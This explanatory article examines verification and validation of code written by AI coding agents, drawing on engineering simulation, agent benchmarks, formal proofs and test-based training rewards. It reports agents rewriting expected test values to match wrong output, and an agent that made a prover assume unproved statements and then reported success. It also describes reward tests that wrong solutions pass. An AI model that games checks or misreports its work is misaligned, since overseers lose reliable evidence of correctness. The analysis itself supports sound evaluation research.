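# Verification and validation in the training and evaluation of coding agents

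## What verification and validation mean, and how they apply to coding agents

Verification checks whether a program does what its specification requires. A specification is any written statement of what the code must do, such as a set of equations, a description of a bug to fix, an interface, or a list of requirements. Validation checks whether the program and its specification serve their intended purpose. Engineers who simulate aircraft and reactors have long distinguished the two, because a program can solve its equations correctly and still make wrong predictions if the equations leave out something important.

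The distinction now applies to coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to write, run and revise code repeatedly until they submit a result. Earlier AI assistants suggested a line or a short block, and a developer read each suggestion before accepting it. Agents write, test and debug whole features, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes developers who accept the result with little or no review.

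Most of the evidence about such code comes from tests. A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. For coding agents, the score is usually the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes the tests. Developers also reward agents during training for code that passes tests. The meaning of both the score and the reward therefore depends on what a passed test is evidence of.

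### Origins of the distinction

The best-known wording comes from Barry Boehm, a software engineer who worked at the aerospace company TRW. He framed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's textbook extract *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits both questions to Boehm's journal article *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), which followed his conference paper *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979).

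Boehm's *Software Engineering* (1979), a survey of the field, already contains the idea behind the two questions. Boehm holds that engineers are responsible for helping to develop a suitable specification and making sure the result is useful to people, as well as for turning a given specification into a correct program. In one of Boehm's examples, a team built a well-structured, modular real-time system that could not keep up with its users' actual workload. An early study of that workload would have revealed the problem. In another, a team programmed an order-processing system with exemplary discipline but spent too little effort defining the overall system's purpose, and the result was more error-prone and frustrating than the clumsy manual system before it.

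Specialists in computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flowing gases and liquids, adapted the two terms to their own work. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, follows Boehm and Frederick Blottner in describing verification as "solving the equations right", which is a matter of mathematics, and validation as "solving the right equations", which is a matter of physics. Roache gives the example of a program for incompressible flow, which assumes that the density of air stays constant. If someone used it to simulate a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20, the results would disagree badly with experiment because the model was the wrong choice, even though the code contained no error.

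In *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) describe verification as comparing a program's output with a known solution, either an exact formula or a highly accurate numerical result, and validation as comparing it with experimental data. They trace the terms to operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, and note that computer scientists use them differently.

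Roache reports that Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, concluded that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. He objects sharply that this conclusion ignores error tolerances and ranges of applicability. His objection seems right for engineering purposes, but it implies that the word "validated" means very little until someone states the tolerance, the range and the use.

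NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as the process of determining the extent to which a model or simulation complies with its requirements and specifications. It defines validation as the process of determining the degree to which a model or simulation represents the real world accurately "from the perspective of the intended uses". Both are therefore matters of degree, and validation also depends on the intended uses. A NASA handbook (2026) repeats both definitions unchanged.

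### A falling ball

Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that predicts how long a ball takes to fall 100 m. The specification gives the school equation for a fall without air resistance, h = ½gt², where h is the height, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Solving for the time gives

t = √(2h/g),

which is 4.5 s for 100 m. The program may use this formula directly or add up the motion in small time steps. Either way a programmer can compare the output with the exact answer, 4.5152 s to four decimal places, and can shrink the steps (a convergence test) until the two agree as closely as the computer's arithmetic allows. Verification succeeds to any precision that anyone could want.

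Now let the ball be a table-tennis ball. Air resistance on it grows roughly with the square of its speed, and at about 9 m/s the resistance balances the weight, so the ball stops accelerating. Write v for this terminal speed and u for the speed at time t. The equation of motion is then

du/dt = g(1 − u²/v²).

For a ball that starts from rest the solution is u = v tanh(gt/v). Adding up the distance covered gives h = (v²/g) ln cosh(gt/v), and solving that for the time gives

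t = (v/g) arccosh(exp(gh/v²)).

With h = 100 m and v = 9 m/s, the exponent gh/v² is about 12.1 and the fall takes about 11.7 s, so the verified program is off by more than seven seconds. Adding decimal places or searching for bugs will not correct the error, because every line follows the specification.

The equation without air resistance is still nearly right for some drops. As the terminal speed v grows, the longer formula approaches √(2h/g). A dense ball with a terminal speed of 80 m/s takes 4.6 s to fall the 100 m, close to the program's answer. Even the table-tennis ball, dropped from 1 m, takes 0.46 s against a predicted 0.45 s. Whether those errors matter depends on what the person wants the number for. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the region of inputs over which a program's results compare favourably with the thing it is meant to match. Roache holds that nobody can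 validate a code, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it.

A bad way to repair the program is to change g from 9.81 to 1.45 m/s² and leave the equation alone. The program then returns 11.7 s for a fall of 100 m, but it returns 3.7 s for a fall of 10 m, when the formula with air resistance gives 1.7 s. Engineers call adjusting parameters to fit a known result "calibration". It has legitimate uses, but matching the result used for tuning is poor evidence that the program is right in other cases. A coding agent can make this sort of repair when it edits its code until a failing test passes.

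### From a need to a program in use

Software development goes from a person's real need to a specification, then to code, and finally to the code in use. Verification and validation check different links between these stages.

| Link | Kind of check | For the falling ball | For a coding agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to specification | Validation of the specification | Does the equation describe the ball that someone will drop? | Does the issue text or list of requirements describe what the users need? |
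| Specification to code | Verification | Does the program return √(2h/g)? | Does the change do what the text and the interface require? |
| Code to use | Validation in operation | Does the prediction match a stopwatch? | Does the program cope with its users' data, load and hardware? |

NASA calls the two kinds of validation in the table conceptual validation, which examines the model or design before anyone relies on running code, and empirical validation, which examines the operating simulation. *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a set of university notes on software testing, separates validation from verification in nearly the same way for ordinary software: validation compares pieces of work with what users actually require, while verification checks that the pieces are consistent with one another.

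Mathematical proof, the strictest form of verification, does not reach past its own link. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) sets out what such a proof establishes. Let φ be a condition on the program's starting state and ψ a condition relating the starting state to the final one. The program is correct, in this sense, if for every starting state s and every final state t:

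if φ(s) holds, and the program started in s finishes in t, then ψ(s, t) holds.

(Showing that the program finishes requires a separate proof.) For the ball, φ might be "the height is positive" and ψ "the answer lies within a thousandth of a second of √(2h/g)". A proof shows that the program meets this specification. Validation checks whether φ and ψ capture what the person asked for, which becomes a practical concern when the agent writes its own specification. Narrowing φ to an easy case can leave out the behaviour the person wanted. For example, if φ allows only a height of zero, a program that always returns zero is provably correct.

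Collofello's *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (1988) relays Howden's argument that there are no absolute proofs of correctness, only proofs that one description of a product is equivalent to another. Language models have made this point more urgent by making proofs easier to produce. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) says that with much of the search for proofs automated, the bottleneck moves to producing the right specification. Agents can infer specifications from code, documentation and issue reports, but developers then have to judge whether these express what users want. An automatic check compares the code only with the specification, so somebody still has to compare the specification with the user's intent. *Intent Formalization* therefore overstates what formal specifications can do alone when it calls them the only scalable way to check that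 generated code matches a user's intent once human review drops away.

### Where the expected result comes from

What a passing test shows depends on where its expected result comes from, so a reader often cannot tell from the test's form whether it is verification or validation. For example, a test might run the ball program for a height of 100 m and compare the answer with a stored number. If the number came from √(2h/g), a pass is verification. If it came from timing a real table-tennis ball with a stopwatch, a pass is validation, at least for that ball and that height. If it came from an earlier run of the same program, a pass shows only that the program's answer has not changed. The same applies to business software, where the expected total on an invoice may come from the wording of the requirements or from a real customer's invoice that the accounts department confirmed.

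Some origins fall in between. The figure of 11.7 s above came from a better equation, not from dropping a ball, and that equation still assumes calm air and a fixed relation between speed and resistance. Roache discusses a similar case, in which a simplified flow program agrees with one that solves the fuller equations. He would let an engineer claim "justification" of the simplification, but he thinks "validation" claims too much until someone has compared the results with an experiment. NASA is more permissive. It calls whatever a result is compared with a referent, which can be the real system, a similar system or a more faithful simulation. The difference matters less in practice if whoever reports the comparison names the referent, since readers can then judge how much it differs from the real system.

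The rule also explains a weakness in tests that agents write for themselves. Roache saw no harm in letting the author of a code verify it, and would trust the results if the author presented them in full. But that author compares the code with a mathematical solution that the author is not free to invent. An agent that writes both the code and the tests from an issue text bases them on the same reading of it, so code that follows a misreading will pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports a pre-registered study in which the builder's code was correct, but its own tests missed faults that a separate verifier, starting from a fresh context, detected. Only that verifier revealed the ambiguities in the specification, and using a model from another provider added nothing.

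The study covered only tasks no larger than a single function, so it leaves open how much independence larger jobs need. A fresh reader of the specification still takes its expected results from the specification, so its tests remain verification. The ambiguities, however, can be raised with the person who wanted the software, and the answers can correct the specification itself.

### Where software differs from a simulation

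The analogy between simulations and agents' code is exact when agents write simulations or scientific analyses, so NASA's definitions apply to that work unchanged. Most software, however, does not represent another system. A payroll program, for example, pays employees rather than predicting what they will receive. Its output has no separate reality to resemble, so validation cannot mean checking for "accurate representation of the real world" and has to mean checking that the program is fit for its intended use.

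This makes users the judges, whereas for Roache "nature is the final jury". Users' requirements change. Boehm cites a sample of IBM projects in which requirements changed by 25% on average during development. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) observes that people often cannot spell out their expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. Users also adapt to the software they get. Boehm describes users who build working habits around the deficiencies of a new system and then resist changing them, whereas a ball falls the same way whatever a program predicts. Evidence that software suits its users can therefore go out of date even if the code stays the same.

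Physical systems also tend to respond more smoothly to changes in input than software does. If a simulation agrees with experiment at two nearby speeds, an engineer has some reason to trust it between them. Roache concedes that his tests might miss a hidden limit on some range of inputs, but thinks it would take "some strange coding". Such limits are common in everyday software, where a discount may start at the hundredth item or one country may use a different date format. Agreement on nearby inputs is therefore weaker evidence for software, and a domain of validation is harder to define.

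Evidence from real use is easier to get for much of what coding agents produce than it was for the people who worked out these definitions. A team that runs a website can usually try new code on a small share of its visitors and watch what happens. NASA relies on models because its missions are often one of a kind and flight tests are few and expensive, while commercial aviation can reduce the risk with hours of flying in real conditions. Oberkampf and Trucano mention cases in which no full test is possible, such as the catastrophic failure of a full-scale reactor containment building.

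### Words that clash

Sources disagree about whether "verification" and "validation" are the right names for the activities they describe. Roache concedes that the choice of which word to use for which activity was originally arbitrary. A National Academies Press report derives "verification" from the Latin for truth and "validation" from the Latin for being worth something, and finds that this suits the usual meanings. A Radboud University page, *Verification and validation*, starts from the same Latin word for truth but concludes that computer scientists have the two terms the wrong way round, because checking whether a formula is true of physical reality ought to be called verification.

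Software engineers have not settled on one usage either. Collofello warns that the terms are "often confusing and conflicting" and separates them partly by timing: verification compares the product of each development phase with the requirements from the phase before, and validation evaluates the finished software, including its compliance with the requirements. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a method in which people write detailed specifications for agents to follow. Its "validate" phase mainly checks whether the code meets the specification, which NASA would call verification.

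Machine learning adds three more traps:

- A "verifier" is any automatic check that scores a model's output. *The Verification Horizon* counts tests, written scoring guides and trained reward models as verifiers, and describes verification as checking whether the agent has fulfilled human intent, which is closer to validation. It adds that each of these verifiers is only a proxy for the intent.
- A "validation set" is a portion of data that developers hold back from training and use to choose between versions of a model. It often comes from the same source as the training data, so a good result on it need not mean that the model will do well in use.
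- SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. The "Verified" in its name refers to the people who screened the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. It does not mean that anyone has proved the solutions correct, or tried them out with the projects' users.

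## Checking that the code does what was specified

Every verification method compares a program with something derived from its specification. The methods differ in where the expected result comes from and how much of the program's behaviour they cover. A single test covers one input, while a formal proof can cover every input the specification allows.

### Unit tests and exact solutions

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, usually a single function. For the program that predicts a ball's fall without air resistance, a programmer might check that a height of 0 m gives 0 s, that 100 m gives 4.5152 s, and that a negative height produces an error message. These tests run in moments, so developers can repeat all of them after every change.

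Tests check only the cases they cover. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) repeats Edsger Dijkstra's observation that tests can show the presence of errors but not their absence. It also cites an audit of GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the kernels an automatic optimization system had accepted.

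The expected 4.5152 s comes from an exact solution, √(2h/g), which makes that test demanding. When no exact solution is available, engineers can still check properties that every correct answer must have. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of mechanics programs, lists several, including whether forces and energy balance and whether a symmetrical problem gives a symmetrical answer. Wrong programs can pass these checks too, since a program that returned zero displacement everywhere would also give a symmetrical answer.

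### Convergence tests

A program that works in small steps rarely matches an exact solution, so a tester has to decide how much error to accept. A convergence test makes that decision less arbitrary, because the mathematics of the method predicts how fast the error should shrink as the steps get smaller.

Euler's method, the simplest way to compute motion in steps, holds the ball's speed constant during each step and updates it at the end. The computed ball therefore lags behind the exact solution. In 4 s the exact drop, ½gt², is 78.48 m, and the method gives these results:

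| Step (s) | Computed drop (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.518 | 1.962 |
| 0.05 | 77.499 | 0.981 |
| 0.025 | 77.990 | 0.490 |

Each time the step halves, so does the error. To put a number on this, suppose that the error is proportional to the step raised to some power p, which numerical analysts call the order of accuracy. Halving the step then divides the error by 2^p. Write f1, f2 and f3 for the results with successively halved steps. The exact answer cancels out of the differences between them, which leaves (f2 − f1)/(f3 − f2) = 2^p, and so

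p = ln((f2 − f1)/(f3 − f2))/ln 2.

Before rounding, the differences are 0.981 m and 0.4905 m. Their ratio is 2, so p = 1. Euler's method also has a theoretical order of 1, so the program passes. The US National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Method of Manufactured Solutions (MMS)* describes this comparison of theoretical and observed order as a rigorous way to verify code. If the specification had asked for a second-order method, which cuts the error to a quarter with each halving of the step size, the same results would have exposed a mistake, even though all three distances look plausible.

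The formula does not show whether the results are converging to the right answer. A programmer who mistyped g as 9.18 would get 71.604, 72.522 and 72.981 m. These also give p = 1, but they converge to the wrong answer, 73.44 m. A full test therefore measures the error against an exact solution.

### Manufactured solutions

For most practical problems, nobody knows the exact solution. The method of manufactured solutions creates a problem whose solution is known. The tester picks a convenient formula, works out what extra term the equation would need for that formula to solve it, and adds the term to the program.

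Take the equation for a ball with air resistance, du/dt = g(1 − u²/v²), where u is the speed and v the terminal speed. (This equation does have an exact solution, but the procedure is the same for equations that do not.) Suppose the tester chooses u = t². The left side becomes 2t and the right side g(1 − t⁴/v²), so the extra term is the difference between them:

s(t) = 2t − g(1 − t⁴/v²).

The program now solves du/dt = g(1 − u²/v²) + s(t), and its answer should approach t² as the time steps shrink. With v = 9 m/s, Euler's method gives a speed after one second of 0.757 m/s with steps of 0.25 s and 0.880 m/s with steps of 0.125 s. The exact answer is 1 m/s, so halving the step roughly halved the error, as it should. If the programmer had forgotten to square u/v, the results would approach about 0.74 m/s instead.

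No real ball falls this way, but Roache points out in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that such solutions need not be realistic, because verification is purely mathematical. They do have to be complex enough to test every part of the equation. If the tester had chosen u = 0, the program with the missing square would have passed.

In a Sandia National Laboratories report with the same title, Salari and Knupp say the method's strength is that it can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It can miss mistakes that don't, such as one that only slows the program.

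### Comparison with a reference program

Testers can also compare a program's results with those of another program that solves the same problem. The developers of Nalu, a flow-simulation program, do not consider this rigorous, because the other program has errors of its own. The method is still convenient for benchmarks, since a single trusted program can supply expected results for any number of inputs.

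The tolerance can matter as much as the reference. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested agents on PETSc, a library for large simulations. They score accuracy as e^(−ε/τ), where ε is the relative difference from a stored reference result and τ is normally one in a million. A difference of one in a million scores 0.37, and one in 100,000 scores almost zero. Some engineering decisions need far less precision, so a program with a low score may still be useful.

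Zhang and colleagues also hold that passing tests is necessary but not enough for this kind of code, which should use a suitable solver and handle errors properly. Of 54 attempts, 21 scored zero because the code failed an initial requirement, such as compiling or running to completion.

### How well agents check finite-element code

The most detailed evidence on how agents verify scientific code comes from a November 2026 study by Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. They gave 15 language models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which predicts how a structure responds to loads by dividing it into small pieces. The tasks include modeling metal that deforms permanently, thin plates that bend, materials that separate along an interface, and structures that vibrate. Some tasks repeat a computation with fewer ready-made functions supplied, so the 17 tasks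 cover 11 distinct computations.

Each task came with a detailed specification of the required Python function, including its equations, inputs and outputs. A submission succeeded only if its outputs matched those of a reference program on every input in a fixed set. In a separate part of the study, the models wrote tests. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program the researchers assigned to it.

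Every model attempted each task five times, at first without running any code. Skill at writing code is a poor guide to skill at catching errors in it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra did best at writing tests (82.6%) and wrote correct programs in 82.4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna came third at writing tests, though little more than half of its programs were correct.

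Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. The researchers used two setups: SimpleAgent, which only lets a model run Python and submit an answer, and OpenHands, a general-purpose framework with many more tools. They report two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ is the chance that all three do. If c of the five attempts at a task succeed, the estimates are

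Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/C(5, 3) and Pass³ = C(c, 3)/C(5, 3),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes out of five, Pass@3 is 100% and Pass³ is only 10%.

Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent averaged 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass³ across the tasks. Pass@3 is useful to someone who can tell which of three programs is correct, while Pass³ is more useful to someone who relies on the agent repeatedly without such a check. Running code did not always make the models more consistent. With SimpleAgent, GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its Pass³ fell slightly from 38.8% to 38.2%.

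Hamdi and colleagues then examined all 249 runs in which an agent submitted an incorrect program. They found six kinds of failure in how the agents checked their programs, and a single run can show several.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate test configuration and coverage | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a cube aligned with the axes. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
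| Generic consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and other general properties as confirmation that its solver was right. |
| Non-independent verification | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the code and the expected results. |
| Test accommodation | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
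| Unverified post-test modification | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed its code after the tests had passed and did not check the new version. |
| Ineffective test assertions | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

These percentages describe failed runs only. Agents in successful runs may have tested just as narrowly, so the table does not show how much each habit raises the risk of failure. Language models labelled the runs. Three of them agreed completely on 104 runs, and a fourth decided the other 145.

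The benchmark's score comes from a comparison with a reference program, so it depends on that program being correct. Hamdi and colleagues recommend adding known solutions and convergence studies in future work.

### Independence between code and tests

In 28.5% of the failed runs, the tests contained the same error or unchecked assumption as the code, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests.

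Hamdi and colleagues tried this with two agents, a coder that writes the program and a tester that writes tests from the specification. The tester can run the compiled program but cannot see its source code or the coder's conversation. It keeps its tests from one version to the next, sends written feedback, and alone decides when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%.

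One run shows how the tester helped. Fable, the coder, wrote a program for rubber-like materials that matched an exact solution for uniform deformation almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed 7 of 15 tests. After Fable corrected one calculation, four failures remained. Astra then found that shifting the whole boundary sideways did not shift the interior by the same amount, and Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the benchmark's own evaluation. The uniform case had been too simple to test the faulty parts of the code, as u = 0 would have been for the ball.

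The result is exploratory and does not isolate the benefit of separating the roles. Hamdi and colleagues did not run Fable or Astra alone with SimpleAgent, so the pairs differ from the single agents in their models as well as in how they divide the work. The pairs could also run code and use feedback, whereas Fable's 79.4% and Astra's 68.8% on Pass³ were achieved without running code. The two pairings are also hard to rank, since they failed in 6 and 10 of 85 runs. For a fair test, the researchers recommend giving one agent and two agents the same models and computing budget.

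The tester, like the fresh verifier in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, takes its expected results from the specification, so an error in the specification can still get past both agents.

### Programs that run but solve the wrong problem

Scientists often describe a simulation in ordinary language and leave the agent to turn the description into equations. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents get the equations wrong in MOOSE, a simulation platform whose input files list each term of the equations separately. The researchers could therefore read the equations from each file and compare them with an expert's version without running the simulation.

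Three models wrote input files for 220 requests, with one attempt per request. Of the files that ran, between 41% and 60% encoded a different problem from the one requested. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the share was 68%. These differences usually affected the answer. Of 63 faulty files, 56 gave results more than 1% away from the expert's solution, compared with 6 of the 48 files that passed every check.

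Song and colleagues also gave models a list of the mismatches and asked them to repair their files. When the list was based on the expert's specification, it worked better than asking the models to check themselves. When it was based on the model's own reading of the request, the check was still accurate, but some models edited correct code to match their misreading.

Ready-made checks may help agents a little. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents faulty scientific programs to repair. All the agents could run code and had a written description of checks, some of which compute a residual (how far a result is from satisfying the equation it should solve). Only one group also received finished versions of the checks. That group repaired 29 of 30 programs and the other repaired 26 of 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

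Ning and colleagues also tried some of the checks on seven faults they had planted, and the checks caught them all. But the checks flagged only one of the seven failed programs that agents were to repair. Catching planted faults is weak evidence that a check will catch the mistakes agents make.

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In its system, one agent turns a request into a structured specification, another writes and runs the program, and a Judge Agent checks their work. Before the run, the Judge checks, for example, whether the units agree and whether the problem has a single, stable solution. Afterwards, it checks the results against physical limits and conservation laws, such as conservation of mass.

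Yang counts a result as a silent failure if it looks correct, comes with no warning to the user, and differs from an expert's result by more than the accepted tolerance. Across 134 cases, there were 56 silent failures (42%) without the Judge, 8 (6%) with only the checks before the run, and 2 (1.5%) with all the checks. Both remaining failures were at points where a small change in conditions leads to a different kind of behaviour, as when a column under load begins to buckle.

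Of the 134 cases, Yang used 12 to design the checks and built 50 to probe the Judge's limits. The other 72 are better evidence because 12 outside scientists submitted them from their own research. The success rate on these rose from 53% to 89%, though one task still ended in a wrong answer. The scientists had already solved these problems with their own tools, so success means agreement with an expert's computation, not necessarily with measurements. Two failures are also too few to estimate the overall rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval reaches about 5%.

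Yang, the paper's only author, is affiliated with the company developing the system and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator collected the 72 tasks before anyone ran them. Three outside researchers repeated the results on the 12 development problems, but not on the 72 tasks, which matter most.

The system's error bounds also assume that the specification is correct, although a language model writes it. For 4 of 20 inputs designed to cause trouble at this stage, the model wrote a specification with wrong equations. Yang writes in one passage that the Judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75%.

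### What machine-checked proofs add

A formal proof covers every input that its theorem allows, including inputs that nobody would think to test. Lean is a programming language in which the same file can hold a program and proofs about it. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof, so readers do not have to trust the agent that wrote it.

The Lean project (2026) reports that an AI converted the compression library zlib into the Lean language and proved the code correct. One main theorem states that compressing data up to a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an agent's attempt to break the result by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs in search of crashes. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million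 runs.

It did find two faults in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no theorems about it. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on.

The theorem about compression would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, so other theorems or tests have to rule that out.

Errors in the proof checker are rarer but possible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Several groups have written their own kernels, so people can check an important proof with more than one program.

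Writing a good specification is often the hard part. Ye and colleagues avoid writing one by using an existing program as the specification. An agent rewrites a function f as a faster function f′ and proves that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. In one example, the original function searched for the longest increasing sequence in a list by trying every combination. The agent replaced it with a method that fills in a table and proved that both functions always return the same result. The new function ran more than 4,000 times faster.

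Agents produced faster versions, with proofs, of 156 out of 189 small functions, although the median speed-up across all 189 was only about 12%. They also made 92 rewrites with proofs in 17 larger applications, and these applications ran faster in 47 of 51 trial scenarios.

An equality proof shows that the rewrite behaves the same as the old program, including its bugs. The proof covers only the Lean version of the old program, so a proved rewrite would also keep any errors made in translating the program into Lean. Agents had translated the applications from languages such as C and Rust, and Ye and colleagues checked those translations by running both versions on the same inputs. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed.

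### When the specification is wrong or incomplete

Lean accepts a file as long as its statements are well formed, even if they don't express what the user wanted. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) makes this point about specifications that language models write.

Stanford's *VeriBench* has 884 tasks that ask agents to translate Python programs into Lean and to state and prove theorems about them. Files from the two strongest agents, based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, always compiled, but their theorems covered only about a tenth of what the human-approved reference files contained. Many theorems had no proof, because Lean still compiles a file that has "sorry" in place of a proof. Others had proofs but established nothing useful about the program.

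One of the tasks concerns a function that copies data only if the data will fit in the available space. The important theorem is that the function never copies more than will fit, because a theorem that only describes what the function returns would also hold for an unsafe version.

These low scores may partly reflect how VeriBench measures coverage, which relies on a language model's comparison with a single reference. A single reference can be badly misleading. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems that requires an agent's specification to be logically equivalent to a human-written one. The human-written specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings.

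The best agent completed the whole task, from specification to proved program, in up to 96.2% of the cases where the references were sound. Agents may therefore be better at writing specifications than VeriBench's scores suggest, at least for short, clearly described functions.

Specifications can also be tested. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) turns them into executable checks and runs them on inputs from programming contests, including inputs that competitors designed to break one another's solutions. This can reveal a specification that accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones before anyone attempts a proof.

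Larger programs leave more room for omissions. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a language designed for proof. The prover established all 49,280 statements it had to check. For most of the software, though, these statements ruled out crashes and similar errors but did not show that the code computed the right thing. A human reviewer also noticed that, in an early version, an agent had told the prover to assume some statements it could not prove and then reported success.

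Philipp's clearest example of an omission concerns SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers. SSH produces each encryption key by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof still succeeded because the formal specification omitted the required order. Tests in which both ends ran the agent's code might have passed too, since both would have made the same swap. The fault appeared when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation of the standard, and the first encrypted message came out wrong.

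## Tests as the reward in training

When developers train a coding agent with tests, the agent attempts a programming task and a script runs the task's tests on the result. The attempt gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so a fault in the tests can change what the agent learns to do.

### From a merged change to a training task

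Many training tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone describes a problem in an issue, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. The change often includes new tests. The issue can then serve as the task, the merged code as a reference solution, and the tests as a way to score other solutions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe the pipeline that Alibaba's Qwen Team uses to turn merged changes into tasks:

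1. A language model splits the change into the fix and its tests. The pipeline discards changes that have no tests.
2. An agent restores the project to its state before the fix, adds the tests, and writes a script that runs them and reports a pass or a failure.
3. The pipeline runs the script on the broken version, where it must fail, and on the fixed version, where it must pass. If either result is wrong, the agent revises the script and tries again.
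4. A second check rejects scripts that only search the source code for expected text and never run the program.
5. During training, the agent receives the issue and the broken version, and the script scores whatever change it submits.

Repeated attempts at step 3 raised the share of usable environments from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out sample. The pipeline has produced 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 projects. An earlier collection, SWE-Gym, had 2,438 tasks from 11 projects (*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2024). Another laboratory also builds tasks for its model from pairs of issues and pull requests, according to *GLM-5* (2026).

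Collections usually include older tests that must keep passing, so a fix earns no reward if it breaks other behavior they cover. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) adds a run with an empty change, which must earn zero reward.

The reward affects the model through a comparison between attempts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, give the calculation. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, an attempt with reward r receives the advantage

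A = (r − m)/d,

where m is the mean and d the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, m is 0.25 and d is 0.43, so each pass gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat the others. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

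### What the entry check leaves open

If the tests fail before the fix and pass afterward, the environment works, the tests respond to the fix, and at least one solution can earn the reward. But this check covers only two versions of the code, and an agent may submit any number of others, so it doesn't show that every correct solution will pass or that every wrong one will fail. It also compares the tests only with the fix, not with the issue, which is the only description of the problem that the agent gets.

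*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's June 2026 paper, gives examples of the resulting mismatches. One issue consists of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also require an unrelated operator. Another refers the reader to a private chat channel for the details. A third reports that a package fails to load when an optional component is missing, but its tests check plasma physics calculations.

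In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such problems are in three public collections. Of 21,099 candidate tasks, 17,861 passed the usual entry check. An agent then examined each of these, writing deliberately wrong solutions and running the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a plausible wrong solution earned the full reward. In 926, the agent judged that the reference fix did not resolve the issue. The researchers kept 7,500 tasks. In 1,233 of these, the agent first had to rewrite the issue because it left out something needed to pass the tests.

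### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a wrong solution that the tests accept, and a false failure is a correct solution that they reject. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both in an audit of SWE-Gym. In one false pass, the agent's change passed every test but ignored one of the function's options.

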